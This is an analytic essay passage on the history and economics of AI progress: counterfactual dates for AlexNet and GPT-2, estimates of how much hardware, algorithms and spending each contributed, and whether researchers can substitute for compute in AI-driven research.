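Cireşan and colleagues concluded that progress in hardware "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software". Their experiment does not fully support this, because they changed more than the hardware. Before each pass through the training digits, their program stretched, rotated and distorted every image, so the network rarely saw the same picture twice. The elastic distortions, which imitate a shaky hand, came from a 2003 paper. Without the distortions, a network with 12 million weights would probably have memorised its 60,000 examples. They did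 not report training the large networks on undistorted digits, which they would also have needed to do to separate the effect of the hardware from that of the distortions.

Chipmakers had developed graphics chips for computer games. Two groups trained neural networks on them in 2005, but programmers then had to write their calculations as drawing operations, and the gains were modest. In 2007 NVIDIA released CUDA, an ordinary programming language for its chips. That makes 2007 a fair date for the last prerequisite of this experiment, and the wait was three years.

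A supercomputer could have done the job sooner. The training took roughly 10^16 FLOPs, and according to Moravec the fastest machines of 1998 performed a trillion calculations a second. At 25 percent utilization, one of them would have finished in about 11 hours. This estimate is optimistic because the method adjusts the weights after every image, so thousands of processors would have had to exchange messages each time. It also assumes that an owner would have lent a machine that cost tens of millions of dollars, and Moravec thought nobody would use one on AI while more valuable scientific problems were waiting.

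### ImageNet and AlexNet

AlexNet needed far more data than the digit readers because a photograph of a dog can show any breed, from any side, in any light, while digits differ only in shape. AlexNet learned from about 1.2 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 categories. Li's group had collected them from the web and paid online workers to check the labels. Uncompressed, at the size AlexNet used, the photographs take up about 236 gigabytes, 236 times the memory Moravec gives for a supercomputer of 1990.

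AlexNet's methods were mostly old. It was a larger version of the type of network that LeCun's group had used to read digits in 1989, trained by backpropagation. Its developers, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, used a simpler formula for each neuron's output and switched off some neurons at random during training. Andrej Karpathy found that these two changes also reduced the 1989 digit reader's mistakes, so they would have helped on the hardware of the time too. AlexNet's developers wrote that faster chips and bigger datasets would be enough to improve their results further.

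That remark supports MIT FutureTech, since it came from the people who had just achieved the breakthrough. But they were writing about improvements to a method that already worked. The fast chips and the photographs both existed in 2009, when ImageNet appeared, but nobody combined them with the right network for another three years. Part of that time was spent on ordinary research, and the competition based on ImageNet began only in 2010.

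The earlier price estimates suggested that machine time for AlexNet cost less than $1 million from about 1993, but they did not show how long training would take. A 1990 supercomputer, running at Moravec's figure of a billion calculations a second and 25 percent utilization, would have needed about 60 years, while a 1998 machine would have needed about three weeks. The late 1990s are therefore the earliest practical date for training AlexNet on one machine, even with an enthusiastic sponsor.

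In 1998 the web was young and few people owned digital cameras, but a government sponsor might have scanned a million prints from picture agencies and paid clerks to label them. At one minute per picture, that is about 17,000 hours of work, or roughly nine people for a year. The labels would have been cheap compared with the computer, but somebody had to believe that a million pictures were worth having. Most researchers worked with far smaller collections, on which large networks had little advantage.

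### From counting words to GPT-3

Shannon predicted text by counting. The method is to find every place where a given pair of words occurs in a large collection of English and record which word comes next. After "the United", the next word is usually "States" or "Kingdom". This takes little arithmetic, but it fails on any pair missing from the collection and ignores the words before the pair. Candide, IBM's translation program of 1988, used counts of this kind.

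Elman's recurrent network of 1990 reads one word at a time and combines each with a summary of the words before it. In principle it can use the whole sentence, but the correction signal fades as it passes back through many words, as it does through many layers. The LSTM, published in 1997, reduced this problem by giving the network a longer-lasting memory, but it still had to process words one after another. The transformer of 2017 processes all the words of a passage at once during training and calculates directly how much each should influence the others. This suits graphics chips, which do thousands of calculations at the same time.

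Neural networks often start behind simpler methods and overtake them only when they get more data and computation, as the writer Gwern observes in *The Scaling Hypothesis*. A researcher in 2000 who carefully compared a small neural network with word counts on a small computer could therefore have chosen the counts. Cheap computing could change opinions by letting researchers see neural networks overtake simpler methods, which fits both modern accounts.

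An attempt at GPT-2 in 2005 with the methods of the time would have used an LSTM, which needed 8 to 29 times as much computation as the transformer in the comparison by Gundlach and colleagues. If those ratios hold at GPT-2's size, BlueGene/L at 25 percent utilization would have needed about 2.8 to 10 years to train the LSTM, compared with four months for the transformer. The 2005 claim therefore requires the transformer as well as the machine. With an LSTM, the cost of the machine time needed to reach GPT-2's level would not have fallen below $1 million until sometime between about 2012 and 2016.

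Money was less of a limit by the end of the period. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2, and Gwern puts its cost at about $5 million. Training it took only about twice the computation that OpenAI estimated for AlphaGo Zero, which Google DeepMind had trained to play the board game Go by 2017. A large company could therefore have paid for GPT-3 as soon as the transformer existed, but it would have had no good reason to expect the result. Gwern, who favoured large networks, writes that he had expected the benefits of size to be running out by then.

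GPT-3 could learn a new task from a few examples in its instructions, which GPT-2 could barely do. Dynomight credits scaling laws with encouraging investment. These laws predicted that a larger model would guess the next word more accurately, and GPT-3 roughly matched the prediction, but they did not predict which new abilities would come with that accuracy.

### How much earlier?

The table gives the dates that seem possible under different assumptions, provided that somebody decides to build the system as soon as its inputs are available.

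| Capability and actual date | Possible date | What that date assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Naming objects in photographs (AlexNet, 2012) | about 2010 | ImageNet and CUDA arrive when they did, and a team soon finds AlexNet's methods |
| | about 1998 | somebody knows the methods, lends a supercomputer for weeks and pays for a million labelled photographs |
| Writing a coherent page (GPT-2, 2019) | 2018 | the transformer arrives when it did, and a company trains a large one soon afterwards |
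| | 2012 to 2016 | researchers use the LSTM, spend $1 million on machine time and expect size to help |
| | 2005 | somebody knows the transformer and gets BlueGene/L for four months |
| Learning a task from a few examples (GPT-3, 2020) | 2018 | the transformer arrives when it did, and a company spends about $5 million on one model |

The dates of 2010 and 2018 assume very little hindsight, so a delay of one to two years, which is normal for research, is well supported for all three systems. The 1998 date for images is less certain, because people at the time could have bought every input but had little reason to combine them. Cireşan's experiment makes that date plausible, since it showed that the field had dismissed large plain networks without being able to test them properly.

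For text, the most interesting years are 2012 to 2016, when the LSTM had already been published and graphics chips had become easy to program. A team that believed larger models would work better might then have produced something like GPT-2 three to seven years early, though the LSTM is a worse design than the transformer and would have made each experiment slow and the results discouraging. The 2005 date requires a team to know the transformer design, which nobody published until 2017, and nothing suggests that anyone was close to it.

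## Measuring the shares of hardware, algorithms and spending in AI

Estimates of how early AlexNet and GPT-2 could have arrived depend on how much of AI's progress came from cheaper hardware, how much from better methods and how much from larger budgets. Several groups have tried to measure these shares for the years since 2012. They use effective compute, which is the computation a developer uses multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. A method is more efficient if it needs less computation to reach the same performance. If a new method needs half as many FLOPs as the old one, each FLOP counts double.

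### Three growth rates and three shares

The computation in a training run equals the money spent on it times the number of FLOPs a dollar buys. This gives an accounting identity:

effective compute = spending × FLOPs per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Suppose spending grows eightfold while algorithmic efficiency doubles and hardware stays the same. Effective compute grows sixteenfold, which is four doublings. Spending supplied three of them and algorithms one, so their shares are 75 and 25 percent. Counting doublings, as the chess tests did, is the same as taking logarithms:

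share of a factor = log(growth of that factor) / log(growth of effective compute)

Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation used to train notable AI models grows 4.1-fold a year. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* cites a figure from Epoch AI that the computing speed a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold a year. The 40-fold fall in price between Titan in 2012 and rented H100s in 2026 averages the same rate. Dividing 4.1 by 1.3 implies that spending on a training run grows about 3.2-fold a year. The table adds two published estimates for algorithms.

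| Factor | Growth per year | Share if algorithms improve 3-fold | Share if algorithms improve 6-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on a training run | 3.2-fold | 46% | 36% |
| FLOPs per dollar | 1.3-fold | 10% | 8% |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3-fold or 6-fold | 44% | 56% |
| Effective compute | 12-fold or 25-fold | 100% | 100% |

With the lower estimate, money contributed slightly more than algorithms. With the higher one, algorithms contributed more than money and hardware together.

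The growth in training runs is also uncertain, because the 4.1-fold figure dates from 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that the total supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If training runs now grow only that fast, the 44 percent share for algorithms rises to 48 percent.

Better chips have the smallest share in every version. If they stopped improving and nothing else changed, effective compute would still grow about 9.5-fold a year instead of 12-fold. But spending cannot grow 3.2-fold a year for long. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $10 trillion in ten years. Once budgets level off, growth can come only from cheaper chips and better algorithms, so a halt in chip improvement would matter much more.

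### How researchers measure algorithmic efficiency

The most direct way to measure progress in algorithms is to fix a level of performance and find, for each year, the least computation any model has needed to reach it. Hernandez and Brown did this for image recognition in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They found that matching AlexNet's accuracy took 44 times less computation in 2019 than in 2012, a gain of about 1.7-fold a year.

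The measured rate of algorithmic progress depends heavily on the accuracy level chosen. According to *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), the computation needed to name 60 percent of photographs correctly halved every 7.7 months, while for 88 percent it halved every 0.67 months. The second rate would mean a gain of over 200,000-fold in a year. It is probably so high because the record is short and includes few models, and an early one used far more computation than it needed.

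Another method fits one formula to many models at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used the scores of about 230 models published since 2012. They started from a scaling law that relates a model's error in predicting the next word to its size and training text:

error = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the amount of training text. E is the error that remains however large N and D become, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. Ho and colleagues multiplied N and D by factors that grow at a steady rate each year. A 2020 model thus counts as larger, and as trained on more text, than a 2015 model with the same N and D. They used the best-fitting growth rates as their measure of algorithmic progress.

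"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" found that the computation needed to reach a given error halved about every 8.4 months, which is a 2.7-fold improvement a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1.8-fold to 6.4-fold. The commonly quoted figure of 3-fold a year comes from this estimate. Extended over 2014 to 2023, the trend gives a 22,000-fold gain from algorithms, while the computation used in training runs grew about a million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for 42 percent of the combined gain and computation for 58 percent.

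The same researchers also divided the credit another way. For pairs of models, they calculated how much each input contributed to the drop in error from one model to the other, averaging over the orders in which the inputs could have changed, as one can for the SAT experiment. By this method, bigger models and more text account for 60 to 95 percent of the improvement. The share is 95 percent between a transformer of 2018 and GPT-2 in 2019, because GPT-2 was so much larger.

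Both results rest on the assumption that all laboratories in a given year are equally skilled, which is clearly false. Larger training runs and better methods also tended to arrive together, so it is hard to separate their effects with the formula. Gundlach and colleagues mention a later analysis, according to which correcting for this could cut the estimated gain about tenfold.

### Why the estimates differ so much

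Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, wanted to include recent models, which get nearly full marks on older tests. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability score, then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training FLOPs) + b

In this model, k is how much extra computation helps and b is the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, whose members differ in size but share the same methods. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer could therefore reach the same capability a year later with about a sixth of the computation (e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6).

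The three families gave different values of k, so the gain is 4-fold a year using only LLaMA 2 and 20-fold using only LLaMA 3.1. A low k means extra computation helped little, so the formula attributes more of the observed progress to better methods. Uncertainty within each family widens the range to between 1-fold and 50-fold. In the accounting identity, those limits give algorithms a share of zero to 73 percent.

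The highest estimates are for a slightly different quantity, the speed at which other developers can match a capability that somebody has already reached. For *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the author took a dozen score levels and, for each, drew a line through the models that had set a new record for the least computation needed to reach it. The median gain was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was 57-fold. MIRI's overall guess for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lies between 2-fold and 200-fold.

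The individual lines are very noisy. One level shows a gain of 2.1-fold a year based on two models, and another shows 30,000-fold based on six models released within seven months. In the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind and a co-author of the 2025 study by Ho and colleagues, argued that two wasteful models were responsible for the result. When the post's author removed them, the median was still 16-fold and the average was 44-fold, and Shah withdrew that objection. He still objected that developers increasingly tune models to do well on tests, and that newer models often do more computation when they answer a question, which a count of training FLOPs leaves out. Even so, he thought 3-fold was too low for catching up, and he and the post's author made similar forecasts of about a 13-fold gain over the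 next year.

Catching up can be faster than advancing because followers know the result is possible and often know part of the method. They can also train a small model on the output of a large one, which researchers call distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of a larger model's abilities while using 3 percent of its training computation. Distillation can't help the first developer to reach a given level of ability, so the catch-up rate shouldn't be used to explain how the most capable models improve. It also couldn't have helped anyone in 2005, when there was no large model to learn from.

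Anson Ho, who led the 2024 and 2025 studies and wrote the Epoch AI essay, now guesses that the gain is about 10-fold a year, with an 80 percent chance that it lies between 2-fold and 50-fold. His guess includes the later stages of training, in which developers teach a model that can already predict text to follow instructions and reason. Yet he finds the implications hard to believe. A 10-fold gain each year would make the methods behind DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, about a million times more efficient than those behind GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, but the two models' designs don't look that different.

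Much of the gain credited to algorithms may come from data. Developers now filter their training text carefully and write or generate examples of the tasks they want a model to learn. The accounting identity has no term for data, so better text is counted as a better algorithm. This matters when asking whether GPT-2 could have been built in 2005, because the text and the network design were separate problems for different people then.

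A narrower measurement avoids some of these difficulties. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that algorithmic progress cut the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level of accuracy by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year, far below Ho's 10-fold. If the whole gain carried over to the 2005 claim, BlueGene/L would have needed about four hours instead of four months. That may be too optimistic, because some of the gain could come from programs that suit modern chips. But a few days would be enough even if most of the gain were lost.

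### The computation that finds ideas

The identity gives spending and algorithms separate shares, but developers spend much of their money on finding better algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90 percent of its research and development computing in 2024 for experiments and only 10 percent for final training runs. It also cites an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model. Staff numbers at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. The identity credits the resulting improvements to algorithms, although a larger budget paid for them.

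In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett of MIRI estimated the computation used to develop 36 innovations in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He found the paper that introduced each innovation, added up the FLOPs in all its reported experiments, and estimated the speed of the machines used. Nine of the 36 needed almost no FLOPs because they only rearrange the same arithmetic to run faster, though testing them can take many chips at once.

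For the other innovations, FLOPs per innovation grew 2.5-fold a year. FLOPs per dollar grew only 1.3-fold, so researchers nearly doubled their spending each year on the experiments behind a typical innovation. If chips stopped improving, they would have to increase that spending 2.5-fold a year to keep up the trend.

Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could have developed under a limit on computing. A limit equal to the computing used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100 chips, would have ruled out only about half. He concluded that such limits alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. If he is right, progress would continue without better chips, and perhaps without more chips, though with fewer innovations.

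The transformer took relatively little computation to test. Its developers used eight graphics chips, and the reported experiments took about 4 × 10^19 FLOPs. In 2005, the BlueGene/L supercomputer could have done that arithmetic in five days at 25 percent of its peak speed. One of the fastest machines of 1998 would have needed about five years. Researchers could therefore have tested the transformer in 2005 if somebody had thought of it and BlueGene/L's owners had lent them the machine.

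These figures leave out failed experiments and earlier research that the papers built on, so finding the transformer took more computing power than the figures show. But researchers with less computing power might have designed smaller experiments.

A more serious objection is that Barnett counts every innovation equally. A team at the University of Chicago's XLab reviewed the literature for Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* and reports that the largest advances needed a lot of computation to develop and validate. If so, the half of the innovations that fell within Barnett's limit could account for much less than half of the progress. The transformer is hard to classify because the original experiments were small, but its full value appeared only when people trained much larger models.

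### Methods that pay off only at scale

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out where the 22,000-fold gain came from. They took a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. The gains also overlapped, so the improvements together gave only a 7.9-fold advantage over the older LSTM design, compared with the 21.7-fold expected from multiplying their separate effects.

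Their comparison of the two designs at different sizes had shown the transformer's advantage growing with the amount of computation. Extending that trend to a typical notable training run of 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs, they got these gains:

| Change | Gain at the scale of 2023 |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the early transformer | 352-fold |
| Better balance between network size and amount of text | 3.7-fold |
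| All the other changes they included | 2.6-fold |
| Total | about 3,360-fold |

The first two changes produce 88 percent of the total gain, measured in logarithms, and both help more in large training runs. With only 10^16 FLOPs of compute, a developer would have gained about 20-fold from the same decade of research. Gundlach and colleagues point out that this is less than the 32-fold gain from hardware over ten years of Moore's law, the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

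A 3,360-fold gain from algorithms over 11 years is about 2.1-fold a year. If the compute used in training runs grew 4.1-fold a year, algorithms account for 34 percent of the growth in effective compute, measured in logarithms. The 20-fold gain available to somebody with a small computer is 37 percent of the 3,360-fold gain on the same scale, or about 13 of those 34 percentage points. The other 21 or so needed both the new method and a large training run, and, as in the SAT experiment, we can't tell from the data which of the two should get the credit.

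The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the method used for comparison. If developers train the same kind of modern model every year with more and more computation, its advantage over an LSTM grows 63 percent a year, even though nobody has invented anything, while its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays the same. A fast published rate of algorithmic progress may therefore partly reflect growing budgets.

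The weakness of this analysis is its extrapolation. The largest LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOPs, about 100,000 times less than the scale for which the researchers state their result. The researchers also borrowed a rough figure for one method they did not test, and did not count the gains from better data and later stages of training. Ho notes that capabilities improved over a recent year without much growth in training computation, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

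If the extrapolation is right, it weakens one of the dates suggested for GPT-2. The estimate that an LSTM could have reached GPT-2's level for $1 million between 2012 and 2016 was based on the LSTM needing 8 to 29 times as much computation as a transformer. At 352 times, training would take about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOPs, which would have cost about $11 million in machine time even in 2016. A large company could have afforded that, but it would have had to choose the less efficient design on purpose or know of no other.

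Gundlach and colleagues' result is more pessimistic than Barnett's about what would happen if chips stopped improving. Developers would keep getting larger gains from existing methods while budgets grew. Once training runs stopped growing, those gains would stop growing too, and only new ideas could add more, though small tests might not reveal the best of them.

### Whether researchers can replace computers

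If computing power stopped growing, companies could still hire more researchers or use AI systems to do research. How much this would help depends on whether researchers can manage with fewer experiments. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of computing, companies use σ percent more computing per researcher. A high σ means that researchers and computing can easily replace each other, while a σ near zero means that companies need them in fixed proportions, as a driver needs one car.

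Suppose research effort depends equally on labour and computing, and a company increases its research labour a hundredfold but keeps the same computers. Research effort rises about 35-fold if σ is 2.6 and doesn't rise at all if σ is 0.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing, from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources during 2014–2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, this gives σ = 2.58, so the two are good substitutes.

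But experiments also became more expensive as models grew, because a company has to test ideas for improving a large model on fairly large models. Whitfill and Wu therefore reran the calculation, counting how many experiments near the size of the leading models a company could afford instead of how many FLOPs. The estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that adding researchers achieves nothing without more large experiments.

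The data are too weak to show which of the two is right. There are only 27 yearly observations, from four companies, and the staff counts include people who do no research. Whitfill and Wu also had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. The estimate that OpenAI used 90 percent of its research and development computing for experiments that year implies that research used nine times as much computing as training, although the definitions may differ. A constant error would not change the result, but a ratio that shifted over the decade could change it a lot, especially in the second calculation.

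The value of σ affects whether progress could speed up without limit if AI systems did the research and the supply of chips were fixed. Better algorithms would let the same chips run more AI researchers, who would find still better algorithms. If σ is above 1, Whitfill and Wu think this loop could speed up without limit, provided that ideas become harder to find only slowly. Studies disagree on whether they do. If σ is below 1, the fixed number of experiments holds research back however many AI researchers there are. Progress could then speed up without limit only if each discovery made the next so much easier that a fixed team of humans would also have kept accelerating, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

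Later work has not settled the matter. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu wrote with other researchers, calls the pair's earlier findings inconclusive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI systems taking over research tasks but leaves limits on computing power for experiments to future research.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* instead estimates the strength of the whole feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. It calculates that progress could keep accelerating, with no growth in human labour or computing power, if each one-point rise in a general index of AI capabilities made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Engineers' reports suggest the gain per point has been about 9 percent since AI systems began writing code on their own. At that rough figure, AI researchers with a fixed supply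 of chips would still make progress, but each gain would come more slowly than the last. According to the paper, the figure has been rising.
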